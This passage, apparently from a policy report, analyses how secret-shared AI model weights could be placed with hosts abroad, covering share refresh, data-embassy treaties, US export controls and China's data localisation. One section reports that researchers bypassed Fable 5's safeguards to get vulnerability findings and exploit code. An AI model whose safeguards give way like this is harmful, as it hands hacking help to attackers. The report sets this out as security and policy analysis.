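Refresh also fails if too many hosts keep their old shares. If the first three hosts still have 62, 97 and 41 in a backup, anyone who obtains those shares can rebuild the secret, however many times the hosts have refreshed since. In the example layout, at least three of the five hosts must delete their old shares, so that no more than two from any one period survive. They must also delete the seeds and the values they exchanged, because a host can use these to work backwards from its new share to its old one.

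Deleting a share completely is difficult because cloud companies make automatic backups and storage drives can keep copies of data that the user has deleted. A host may also be under a preservation order that forbids the deletion. The other hosts can't verify the deletion, since a host that secretly kept a copy would behave exactly like one that didn't.

### Can an agency that enters one host enter several?

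An agency that can break into a professional host in Zurich can probably break into another in Singapore. On this view, a threshold of three only makes the agency repeat the same job. The usual reply is that every additional host means more work for the agency and another chance for someone to notice. If each intrusion had a one in ten chance of discovery (an invented figure), the chance of discovering at least one of three would be 27 percent.

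Refresh strengthens the reply because it also limits the time the agency has to collect shares. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agency has a 5 percent chance each week of breaking into any given host, and that its successes at different hosts are independent. Without refresh, an agency that collects shares for a year has a 93 percent chance of entering each host and is almost certain to get at least three shares. If the hosts refresh their shares and reinstall their machines every week, the agency has to enter three of them in the same week. The chance of that is about 0.12 percent in any week and about 6 percent over a year.

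But the calculation fails if the hosts have the same weakness. If all five run the same software, and the agency has a 5 percent chance each week of finding a flaw that opens every copy, it has a 93 percent chance of getting the model within a year, whether or not the shares are refreshed.

The SolarWinds attack of 2020 supports both sides. Hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence hid spying software in an update to a network management program, and about 18,000 customers installed it. The hackers then broke further into roughly a hundred companies and nine US federal agencies without having to find a separate way into each. But after about nine months, one victim, the security company FireEye, noticed an intrusion and traced it to the update, and its warning exposed the whole operation. For model weights, nine months would have been far too long, because a state that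 has already rebuilt a model loses little when someone discovers the theft.

Breaking into each extra target may also be getting easier. Schantz writes that AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws at a speed that was hardly imaginable before. The same systems can help hosts find and fix flaws, but an intruder needs only one serious flaw that a host has left unfixed.

The reply is therefore convincing only if the hosts have different operating systems, cloud providers and administrators. Ideally, they would also use separately written programs to handle the shares. The owner would then have to pay several teams to build the same system and keep their versions compatible, which would probably cost much more than the refresh traffic.

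## Estonia's data embassy: hosting under treaty immunity

A host normally has to obey the courts of the country where it keeps a share. One exception is a data embassy, which is a data centre, or a room inside one, that holds a foreign state's data and that the host government has promised by treaty not to search. Estonia signed the first such treaty with Luxembourg in 2017. This kind of treaty appeals to a model owner because it directly limits the host government's power to compel access. But it protects the foreign state rather than a company, and that state can open the data centre or room whenever it likes.

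Estonia runs much of its government online, and in 2007 a wave of cyberattacks knocked out banks, newspapers and government websites, according to Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies*. Its diplomats used to carry hard drives of critical data to Estonian embassies abroad, according to ITPro's *Data embassies and sovereign dispersion*. Officials wanted a less manual way to keep the state running after an attack or an invasion. They chose Luxembourg partly because small countries tend to be flexible and partly because it had data centres with the highest reliability rating.

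### What Luxembourg agreed to

The treaty's ten articles are in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation du „Agreement between the Grand Duchy* (2017), the bill that put them before Luxembourg's parliament. Luxembourg provides a dedicated space in a data centre, and Estonia pays rent and owns the equipment inside. No Luxembourg police, judicial, military or administrative official may enter without Estonia's approval. The equipment has immunity from "every form of legal process". The data count as archives of the Estonian state, so Luxembourg may not search or seize them. Estonia may also encrypt its communications and send data by diplomatic courier.

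The one exception is that Luxembourg can presume Estonia's approval to enter in a fire or another emergency that needs immediate protective measures. The treaty doesn't specify who decides that an emergency exists. In practice, the officials at the door would decide. The exception covers only entry, so it would not entitle the police to copy a drive.

Luxembourg must protect the space as well as it protects its own. According to the Chambre des Députés' *Rapport de la Commission des Affaires étrangères et européennes* (2017), this means meeting NATO's standards for physical security. The committee also thought the risk of an online attack was fairly small because the centre would have no connection to the internet.

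Estonia began by backing up ten databases in its data embassy. Digital Watch's *Estonia backed-up national data in its data embassy in Luxemburg* mentions the treasury's payment system, the pension, business, population and land registers, and the database of identity documents. It places the data embassy in the municipality of Betzdorf, although ERR News' *Estonian government approves setting up data embassy in Luxembourg* had reported that the servers' location would remain secret.

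Each ministry encrypts its backup before sending it to the data embassy over a private connection, and must test every year that it can restore the data. ITPro reports that Estonia has also added more datasets and, in 2026, a live government cloud, which gives its agencies a working site abroad. A site with treaty immunity could therefore take part in multi-party computation (MPC) as well as store a share of the weights.

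Estonia doesn't let anyone alter or delete a backup once it is in Luxembourg. This rule makes sense for a population register, but it would defeat proactive refresh if applied to weight shares.

### Why an embassy's protection was not enough

Estonia and Luxembourg wrote into their treaty that the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961, which protects embassies and their archives, was "not sufficient" for hosting data. Agnes Kasper, a lawyer at NATO's cyber defence centre, told ITPro that the Convention predates the cyber age and doesn't directly address such arrangements, so the two governments had to write their own specific conditions.

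The Convention protects premises that a state uses for its diplomatic mission, and a locked room of servers with no diplomats in it may not qualify. It also protects the mission's archives, but these would not obviously include a national land register. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court held that a lower court should have admitted a leaked American diplomatic cable as evidence, partly because nothing showed that it had come from the archive of the US embassy in London. Without a separate treaty, a Luxembourg prosecutor could have made a similar argument about Estonia's registers.

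Despite its name, the site is not legally an embassy, and the treaty gives no immunity to any person, according to Luxembourg's explanatory notes. An engineer who looks after the servers can therefore be arrested, unlike an ambassador.

There is no public record of anyone testing the immunity through a search, a court order or an arbitration. The site was already in use by 2019, when Euronews quoted Patrick Houtsch, the head of Luxembourg's government computing centre, as saying that Estonia could not have had "the same guarantees" from a public cloud. But Estonia and Luxembourg are allies in the EU and NATO, and Luxembourg has had no evident reason to want Estonia's pension records, so years without a dispute are weak evidence of what would happen to something as valuable as a frontier model.

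### Monaco's version and the Saudi draft

Monaco signed a similar agreement with Luxembourg on 15 July 2021, and Luxembourg's parliament approved it on 9 November 2022, according to DLA Piper's *New Monaco data embassy in Luxembourg* (2022). The Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg* describes Estonia's and Monaco's as the country's two data embassies. The Gouvernement Princier de Monaco claims in *The Principality and the Grand Duchy Linked by a New Bilateral Agreement* that its data embassy has the same guarantees as a physical embassy. That is roughly right for the room and the data, but the agreement, like Estonia's, gives people no immunity.

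The agreement in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation de l'Accord entre le Grand-Duché de Luxembourg* (2022) is stricter than Estonia's in places. It bars both Luxembourg's officials and foreign officials from the premises. Luxembourg must also give six months' notice before it transfers the premises or changes their manager, except in urgent cases. A model owner would want this notice because a new manager could be a subsidiary of an American company.

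Saudi Arabia has proposed a Global AI Hub Law that would offer this protection more widely. Its communications regulator opened a consultation on the draft on 14 April 2025, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). The draft has three classes of data centre, called hubs.

A private hub is close to the Estonian model. According to Bird & Bird's *KSA* (2025), a foreign government runs the hub and has sovereign immunity there.

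In an extended hub, a separate operator hosts data under the foreign state's law. Pinsent Masons says the foreign government must sign an agreement with Saudi Arabia and guarantee that the operator follows the rules. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* says it is unclear which privileges such a hub would have.

In a virtual hub, an approved service provider hosts customers' software and data in Saudi Arabia under another country's law. No foreign government has to run or guarantee the hub. CMS finds no diplomatic privileges for virtual hubs.

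The Saudi Council of Ministers could end any of these arrangements to protect national security or sovereignty. The privileges would then last for an agreed period or for up to 120 days, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*. Either side must give 24 months' notice to end Estonia's treaty, and when it ends, Luxembourg may hand the data only to Estonia's representative. An owner could move a share out within 120 days, but finding another sponsor and negotiating a new treaty might take years.

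In August 2026 Internet Policy Review still described the Saudi law as a draft. It named Bahrain, which passed its law in 2018, as the only country to have passed a data embassy law. India has explored a data embassy in the United Arab Emirates, and Singapore has considered one in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Could a company use one?

Estonia's treaty gives private customers almost no way to use its protection. It covers equipment that Estonia owns and data that Estonia stores, and it forbids any use of the premises that conflicts with the treaty's purpose. To protect an American company's share, Estonia would have to put it on Estonian drives and accept it as part of the state's archives. Luxembourg could then object that it had agreed to protect government records, not a company's model weights. The company would have no say in the dispute, because only the two states are parties to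 the treaty.

Monaco's agreement is slightly more promising, because it defines Monaco to include any entity the state designates. But the agreement's stated aim is to protect data that Monaco holds in exercising its sovereign powers. A company's trade secret is hard to fit within that aim, even if Monaco has designated the company.

So the owner needs a sponsor, a state willing to claim the share as its own. The sponsor might want a fee, or it might hope to use the model one day, which would make it a poor choice to guard the share. The immunity belongs to the sponsor, so the sponsor can waive it without asking the owner. A contract could forbid this, but the owner would probably have to enforce it against a government, perhaps in that government's own courts.

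A Saudi extended hub would suit a company better because a private operator could run it, though a foreign government would still have to sign the agreement. The virtual hub avoids that requirement, but it would be a bad choice for an American owner. According to Mondaq's *Saudi Arabia unveils draft AI law*, the data would fall under the law of the customer's home state, whose authorities would have powers of investigation and enforcement. An American customer's share would therefore still be subject to American orders while stored in Saudi Arabia.

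An international organisation might be a better sponsor than a state. Luxembourg already hosts data centres for several of them, and a 1946 convention makes the United Nations' archives inviolable wherever they are. No single government could order such an organisation to open its archives, although a member that pays much of the budget could pressure it. Hosting under treaty immunity also suits the international project that Forethought proposed, because the founders who would hold parts of the weights are governments and need no sponsor.

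### What the treaty stops and what it doesn't

The treaty blocks lawful orders by the host state. Luxembourg's police can't search the room, and its courts can't seize the equipment or enforce a preservation order against the data. A site holding weight shares under the same protection could therefore keep deleting old shares on schedule. Requests from other countries also fail if they depend on Luxembourg's authorities to carry them out. EU law expressly allows a member state to refuse a European Investigation Order when an immunity makes it impossible to execute. An American prosecutor would instead have to ask Estonia, which could agree to the request.

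Luxembourg's promise doesn't bind the United States, which can still order the owner to recall the share if the owner has the right to do so. It could also send an order to an American supplier that can log in to the servers. According to Internet Policy Review, Microsoft helped show that Estonia's project was technically viable, and Dell EMC, another American company, supported the cloud infrastructure. Saudi Arabia's plans depend on deals with Nvidia, Google and Oracle. But buying American hardware doesn't by itself give the US government access to the data on it.

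Diplomatic immunity has not stopped intelligence agencies from spying on embassies. In 1985 the United States stopped work on a new embassy building in Moscow after finding listening devices that Soviet workers had built into it. A data embassy has the same weakness, because the host state provides the building. Estonia reduces the risk by encrypting its backups before they leave the country. An owner of model weights could also encrypt a share, but whoever held the key would then become another target for theft or for orders to hand it over.

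A government may also break the treaty. In April 2024 Ecuadorian police forced their way into the Mexican embassy in Quito and arrested Jorge Glas, a former vice-president to whom Mexico had granted asylum. Mexico cut diplomatic relations and sued at the International Court of Justice, but Ecuador kept Glas in prison. Estonia's remedy against Luxembourg would be arbitration, in which each side has two months to appoint its first arbitrator. By then Luxembourg could have copied the share and passed it on.

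Luxembourg has a good reason to keep its word. It wants to be a "centre de confiance numérique" (centre of digital trust) for Europe and perhaps the world, and a single raid could drive away its other customers. That risk would probably deter a search in an ordinary criminal case, but it might not if the government believed that the share was part of a dangerous model and that it had only days to act.

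### One immune site in the example layout

Suppose again that the five hosts are independent local organisations and the owner can't recall its shares. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada then have a combined reach of three. The table shows what happens if a treaty protects only the site in Canada, or all five sites, under different sponsors.

| Immune sites | Sponsor | The three allies' reach by lawful orders | Their reach if they also enter immune sites on their own soil | The sponsor's reach |
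|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3 | 3 | None |
| Canada | Brazil | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Canada | Switzerland | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Canada | United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| All five | Brazil | 0 | 3 | 5 |

If Brazil is the sponsor, the allies are one share short as long as Canada respects the treaty. Switzerland would be a worse sponsor because it already has a host of its own and would need only one more share. Sponsorship by Britain would not protect the model from the alliance, since Britain could collect the Canadian share itself. If Brazil sponsored all five sites, no host government could lawfully order the handover of any share, but Brazil could collect the whole model.

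Moving the share to an ordinary host in Brazil would help just as much, and Canadian police could not break in there. The treaty adds a second state that can get the share, because Brazil can open the room and Canada can break into it. The treaty is therefore useful mainly when the owner can't find a reliable host in the sponsor's own country.

Canada would also have to agree to give up its power over the site. The governments an owner fears most have the least reason to agree, so a small state such as Luxembourg is a more realistic location. If the owner moved the Canadian share there under Estonian sponsorship, the allies could again reach two shares, and Washington would need to persuade only Estonia to get the third. Estonia might find this very hard to refuse because it borders Russia and relies heavily on American military support.

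## The order on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5: export rules for weights

Every layout so far assumes that an American owner is free to send shares abroad, but US export law may restrict this. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models, so the company switched both off for everyone. Commerce withdrew the order after eighteen days. It has since repealed its only rule specifically for model weights, but it still has the powers it used in June.

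### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its filters blocked requests that might help a hacker. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work.

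On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, the letter required Anthropic to have a licence for any export of the two models from the United States, any reexport from one foreign country to another, and any transfer within a foreign country. It also covered access by foreign citizens inside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

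According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. This is the company's assessment of its own product, though it adds that researchers at Commerce's AI testing centre agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

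CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the letter did not require a general shutdown. But the letter took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for Americans too.

On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (Engadget, 2026) cites reports that about 100 organisations regained access to the model. Fable 5 remained unavailable. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

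Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

Mythos 5 remained restricted in practice for at least some weeks after the licence requirement ended. Anthropic says that the export controls on both models ended on 30 June, and the next day it added a note that access to both is "now restored". But in the second half of July, National Law Review still described Mythos as limited to approved American institutions. These accounts are compatible because Mythos 5 was never open to the public. On 30 June Anthropic had restored it only to a set of American organisations and was still working with the government to expand access to its other partners, including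 foreign ones.

One customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company whose developers include Canadians working from Canada, sued on 23 June. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes its claim that losing Fable 5 had caused "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and block its enforcement, but voluntarily dropped its claims after the government withdrew the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). The case therefore ended without a ruling on whether Commerce had the power to issue the letter.

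### The argument over Commerce's powers

Commerce cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

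Legion argued that the order went beyond the 2018 Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legal commentators have given reasons why it might have. Harvard Law Review finds it odd that Commerce restricted every foreign national under a regulation about a defined set of countries, and notes that Commerce did not explain in its letter which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. Just Security adds that "is informed" letters are not new, but that this one was unprecedented in breadth.

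Mayer Brown raises the more basic objection that using a model over the internet may not be an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce advised companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export if they did not receive the technology or source code. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought Commerce lacked that power. But Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for seeing a risk from foreign military intelligence.

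The objection about remote access seems strong, but it would do little to help an owner who wants to place weights abroad. A customer who uses Fable 5 receives only answers, while sending the weights to Zurich transfers the model itself, which is much closer to what export law normally covers. Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might also have relied on an exception for published software, but that would not help this owner, who does not intend to publish the weights.

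### The control on weights that came and went

Commerce had already tried to control weights directly. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule created an export category, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning those whose developers have not published the weights.

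The category covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations. According to a summary on Mondaq, the rule did not cover published weights, or a closed model trained with fewer operations than the largest published one, so the effective threshold would have risen whenever someone published a larger model. A developer could also train a published model further without a licence, as long as the extra training stayed below 10^25 operations or 10 percent of the total, whichever was higher. BIS believed that no existing model met the criteria but expected some to do so soon.

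An owner needed a licence to send covered weights to any country. BIS would normally refuse one unless the destination was on a list of close allies. An exception let companies from those countries receive weights without a licence if they met certain conditions. *Sovereign by necessity* counts eighteen such allies. The United Kingdom and Canada were on the list, but Switzerland and Singapore were not. In the example layout, the rule would have made it easiest to place shares with the United Kingdom and Canada, the two governments most likely to help the United States recover them. An owner could still have used listed countries outside the Five Eyes, such as Finland and Japan.

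The rule also applied to weights trained abroad on American chips or equipment, so an owner could not have avoided it just by training the model in another country.

Nobody ever had to comply with the rule, because Commerce announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, that it planned to rescind it. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the head of BIS told enforcement officials not to enforce it. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, although *Sovereign by necessity* and many other accounts describe the rule as rescinded. National Law Review warned in July 2026 that Commerce could start enforcing it without notice.

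BIS finally removed the category and the rule on foreign-trained weights in an interim final rule released on 16 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) explains that the new rule took effect on 19 November and that the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

Since then no export category has singled out model weights, and no general rule requires a licence to send them to the four foreign countries in the example layout. Some narrower restrictions remain:

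- Weights are still subject to the general rules on embargoed countries, sanctioned parties and military or intelligence uses.
- Under a January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, cloud companies that receive the chips must commit not to transfer model weights trained on them.
- Commerce can still send an "is informed" letter about a particular model or impose interim controls under the 2018 Act.

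The last of these matters most to an owner, because it could create a new licence requirement for the weights overnight.

### Is one share an export?

The export regulations cover "technology", which they define as information needed to develop, produce or use something. A single share contains no information about the weights, so an owner could argue that sending one to Zurich exports only random numbers.

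That is a good argument for one share, but the owner in the example layout sends four shares abroad, and any three can rebuild the model. The foreign hosts together then have everything they need to run it without the United States. Commerce could reasonably treat the four deliveries as the export of one model in parts. If it didn't, anyone could avoid export controls by sending a secret file in two halves, each masked with random numbers.

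The owner could avoid this by never sending enough shares abroad to rebuild the model. Suppose there are four shares, any three of which can rebuild it, and the owner places two with hosts in the United States, one in Switzerland and one in Singapore. The foreign hosts hold only two shares between them, so the whole model never leaves the country. The United States can order the handover of only the two shares on its own territory. If one host is lost, the other three can still rebuild the model.

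But the United States would now need only one more share to rebuild the model, instead of the two it needs in the example layout. It could also prevent anyone from rebuilding the model by seizing both American shares, since the foreign hosts need at least one of them. The owner would have a better argument under export law, but its own government would be able to block the model's recovery.

### The encryption exemption

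The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers* lets a company store encrypted controlled technology on foreign servers without this counting as an export, if the data meet four conditions. The exemption doesn't mention secret sharing, so how it applies to shares is open to interpretation.

The data must first be unclassified. A commercial model would normally meet this condition, but a version trained on classified government documents would not.

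The second condition is end-to-end encryption. The data must stay encrypted from the sender to the intended recipient, and no third party may receive the "means of decryption". The sender and recipient may be the same person, so a company can send encrypted files to a foreign data centre and retrieve them later.

But in secret sharing, the other shares act as a key. Suppose the secret is again 37, modulo 101, but is split by addition between only two hosts. The Swiss host gets the random number 58, and the Singaporean host gets 80, because 58 + 80 = 138 and 138 − 101 = 37. The 80 is 37 encrypted with 58 as the key, a method cryptographers call the one-time pad. Whoever gives out these shares has given one host the encrypted secret and the other the key. With a threshold of three, each host needs two more shares instead of one, and those two together act as the key.

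The owner's lawyers could reply that no single host has the means of decryption, because each has at most one share. The wording allows this reading, since it forbids giving the means to "any third party", not to several parties who might combine them. Commerce could answer that the exemption is meant for data only the sender and recipient can read, but three hosts could combine their shares and read the weights without asking either. An owner would be unwise to rely on the lawyers' reading without asking BIS first.

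The third condition requires encryption using cryptographic modules that comply with a federal standard, FIPS 140-2, or its successors, and key management in line with guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), or "other equally or more effective cryptographic means". Shamir's scheme is more effective than any ordinary cipher against someone with fewer than three shares, but it offers no protection against someone with three. Whether it meets the condition depends on which case Commerce has in mind.

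Finally, the owner must not intentionally store the data in a country in Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo. The list includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and eighteen others, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). None of the five hosts is in one of these countries. But an owner who mainly feared the United States might want a host in one, since China is less likely than Britain to help Washington recover a share. Even perfect encryption would not bring that share within the exemption. (China also has export rules of its own, which could make it hard to get the share back.)

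### Encrypting each share

The owner can satisfy the second and third conditions much more clearly by encrypting every share with an approved cipher before sending it, and keeping the key. The owner is then both sender and recipient, and the hosts could not read the weights even if all five combined their shares.

This extra layer also helps against foreign governments, because a state that seized three shares would still need the owner's key. It helps less against the United States, which can order an American owner to hand over the key. The United States would still have to get three shares, as it would without the layer.

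With the extra layer of encryption, the model is lost if the owner loses the key, and the US government could lock the model by seizing the only copy of the key. The owner could divide the key among the hosts to prevent this, but the hosts would then have both the encrypted shares and the means to decrypt them, which is the problem the extra layer was supposed to solve.

The exemption's terms also rule out ordinary multi-party computation. A host can't add or multiply its share while the share is encrypted with a normal cipher, so the owner would have to give the host the key. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data but is still far too slow to run a frontier model. The exemption therefore suits a model in storage and probably does not cover one in use.

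A transfer outside the exemption counts as an export if the share counts as technology, but it can still be legal, because most exports don't need a licence. At present an owner could probably send readable shares to Switzerland without one. The exemption would matter if Commerce sent the owner a letter like the one in June. A requirement to license every export might well cover a share that a host could read, but not an encrypted share that doesn't count as an export under the regulations.

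### What the State Department decided about tokenization

The State Department, which controls exports of military technology, has a similar exemption. The exemption does not apply to ordinary commercial models, but the department closely followed the structure of Commerce's rule and explained its choices in more detail than Commerce did.

In *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2019), the Department of State responded to a commenter who had asked it to cover tokenization as well as encryption. Tokenization replaces each part of a document with a randomly assigned token, and only someone with the key for that document can recover the original. The department acknowledged that ordinary encryption could at least in theory be deciphered through analysis, unlike tokenization as the commenter described it. But it refused the request because it had no NIST or comparable standard for setting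 a minimum level of protection.

The same reasoning could exclude secret sharing, which also relies on randomness rather than a cipher. An official deciding whether a particular system is good enough would want a standard to check it against, however strong the mathematics. NIST published a report on threshold schemes in 2019 and, in 2023, a draft call for researchers to submit schemes for evaluation. Both were steps towards possible recommendations, and neither is a standard an exporter could cite. If NIST eventually approves a method of secret sharing, the State Department's reason for refusing tokenization would no longer apply to that method.

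Several commenters also asked the department to let systems decrypt data on the way to the recipient, for example to check for viruses or spelling mistakes. The department refused because the data must stay encrypted whenever it is outside an authorised security boundary. A host that decrypts its share to run a model does much more with the data than a virus scanner does.

The current text of eCFR's *§ 120.54 Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports* also requires the intended recipient to be the sender, an American in the United States, or someone with permission to receive the data. Commerce's exemption has no such limit. If Commerce adopted one, a foreign host could still store a share for the owner, but it could no longer argue that it was itself the intended recipient.

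### Chips for the hosts

The November 2026 rule removed the control on weights but made it harder for some hosts to get the hardware for live computation. It requires a licence to send certain advanced AI chips, and servers containing them, to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand or Brazil. BIS says chips sent to these countries are at heightened risk of reaching prohibited users, and it may add more countries.

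A host in Singapore that only stores a share needs ordinary drives, so the requirement would not affect it. It would affect a host that runs a large model by MPC, which needs many advanced chips. BIS will consider applications case by case, so the US government will have a say in whether a particular host can run the model. Moving the Canadian share to Brazil would reduce the number of shares within the Five Eyes' reach to two, but it would also make a second host subject to the requirement if that host runs the model by MPC.

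The requirement does not apply if the recipient, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States, provided the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. This exception creates the wrong incentive for an owner trying to limit American reach, because the easiest way to equip a host in Singapore is to choose an American company's subsidiary, whose share US courts can probably reach through the parent. The government would also learn from the reports who has the chips and where they are.

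Another part of the rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world. An exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that sells large amounts of computing power to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The threshold is the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA. A centre that already has the chips also needs a licence if it later starts serving such customers. A Swiss host could therefore come under American export rules if it also rents computing power to Chinese companies. An owner therefore has reason to ask a host about its customers as well as its shareholders.

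Commerce's authority is again in doubt. BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider does not send the user any goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which has not become law, and questions whether the agency can impose every part of the rule without it. A host could challenge the rule on these grounds, but it would have trouble buying American chips in the meantime.

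### Counting the shares again

The table shows each host's likely position under the current rules. Here, "storage" means a share encrypted with a key only the owner holds, and "live computation" means a share the host can read.

| Location of the host | Storage | Live computation |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Not an export | Not an export, unless foreign staff can access the share |
| United Kingdom, Canada or Switzerland | Probably exempt | Arguably an export, but no general licence requirement |
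| Singapore, or Brazil as a replacement for Canada | Probably exempt | As above, but advanced chips need a licence unless the host has an American parent |
| China or another arms-embargoed country | Not exempt | Not exempt, and access to advanced chips is restricted |

Export rules don't by themselves give the United States any shares, because a letter like the one in June forbids transfers without a licence but doesn't order anyone to hand anything over. If five independent hosts already have their shares and the owner can't recall them, the United States can reach one share both before and after the letter.

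The letter could still stop the owner from using the model. Rebuilding it in Zurich would require the Singaporean host to send its share to Switzerland, which Commerce could treat as a reexport. The hosts also exchange data across borders whenever they refresh their shares or compute on them. A Swiss host with no American business might ignore the letter, but it would risk losing access to American chips and software. The owner has less choice, because it is an American company and its managers could face prosecution.

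An owner might also shut down more of its service than the letter requires. Anthropic cut off its American customers because it could not separate them from the foreign ones in time. A model owner who received a similar letter might tell every host to stop computing while its lawyers decided whether a share counts as an export. The service could then stop even if it is true that a single share contains no information.

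The United States would gain much more from a letter that arrived while the owner was still sending out shares. Suppose the owner has sent the Swiss and Singaporean shares but still has the other three on its computers. After the letter, it would need a licence to send the British and Canadian shares, and a separate order to hand over all three remaining shares would give the government the whole model. Anthropic's letter came three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so an owner would be safer placing its shares before announcing the model.

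## Apple's iCloud keys in Guizhou: laws that keep data in one country

Unlike export rules, which control what may leave a country, data localization laws require companies to store certain data inside it, so the government can obtain the data without a foreign host's cooperation. To comply with such laws, Apple moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data to China in 2018, along with the encryption keys.

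### How the keys got to China

From 2014, Apple stored some Chinese customers' encrypted data on servers belonging to state-owned China Telecom but kept the keys in the United States. Chinese authorities had to go through the American legal system to read an account, according to Arab News' *Apple moves to store iCloud keys in China, raising human rights fears* (2018), a Reuters report. The encrypted data and the keys were in different countries, much like two shares that are both necessary.

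Apple told the affected customers on 10 January that Guizhou-Cloud Big Data (GCBD) would take over the service on 28 February (Reisinger, *Here's When Apple Will Hand Over Chinese iCloud Data*, 2018). The provincial government of Guizhou set up and funded GCBD. The company also manages the $1 billion data centre built for the purpose, with technical support from Apple (Caixin Global, *Apple Hands Off China iCloud Data Operations*, 2018). By July GCBD had moved all the customer data to China Telecom's cloud business (MacRumors, 2018).

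Apple said Chinese law required that a Chinese company operate cloud services for Chinese citizens and that the data be stored in China. These are separate requirements. The storage requirement is in the Cybersecurity Law of 2017, and The Hacker News' *Apple Moves iCloud Data and Encryption Keys for Chinese Users to China* (2018) notes that it applies to "critical information infrastructure operators". The requirement for a Chinese operator comes from telecoms licensing, which largely excludes foreign companies from running a public cloud. Amazon sold its Chinese cloud infrastructure to a local partner two months before Apple's announcement, according to Israel Defense's *Apple to Hand Chinese iCloud to China's Government-Owned GBCD*.

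Apple said it had argued against applying these laws to iCloud and lost. It said closing the service would have left its Chinese customers with less privacy and security. It also said that it alone would control the keys, that they would open only Chinese customers' data, and that the partnership gave China no backdoor.

Critics doubted that this would help much. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in *Apple in China* (2018) that neither Apple nor the Chinese press had explained how secure the data were, wherever Apple stored them. Amnesty International noted in *When Profits Threaten Privacy* (2018) that the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give the police and state security "technical support and assistance", and concluded that GCBD would have few, if any, legal ways to refuse a request. Human rights activists recalled that Yahoo had once handed over user data that led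 to the imprisonment of two Chinese democracy advocates.

The contracts don't establish who can read the data, because a company can reserve a right of access without being able to decrypt anything. According to Israel Defense, customers in 2018 had to accept that both Apple and GCBD would have access to everything they stored. Under the current version of Apple's *iCloud operated by GCBD Terms and Conditions*, GCBD "may have access" to the data and may disclose it as the law allows.

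The New York Times reported in May 2021, from internal documents and interviews, that state employees physically manage the computers and that the keys are in the same data centres as the data they unlock. China would not approve the devices in which Apple normally keeps its keys, so Apple designed new ones. The newspaper found no proof that the government had read the data. Apple may well control the keys through its software, but the machines are in a state-owned company's buildings, so the protection depends on how well the new devices resist attack by that company.

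### A shorter route for the police

Apple requires foreign governments seeking the contents of an ordinary account to comply with American law, for example through a mutual legal assistance request or a CLOUD Act agreement. Apple's *法律程序指南*, the Chinese edition of its guide for foreign authorities, directs requests about mainland accounts to GCBD instead.

Chinese police can issue a warrant without a court's approval. The New York Times reported that the arrangement also avoided the American ban on giving customers' data directly to Chinese police, because GCBD, not Apple, became the data's legal owner. Similarly, if a model owner relies on a law that binds American companies, transferring a share of the weights to a foreign company may remove that protection.

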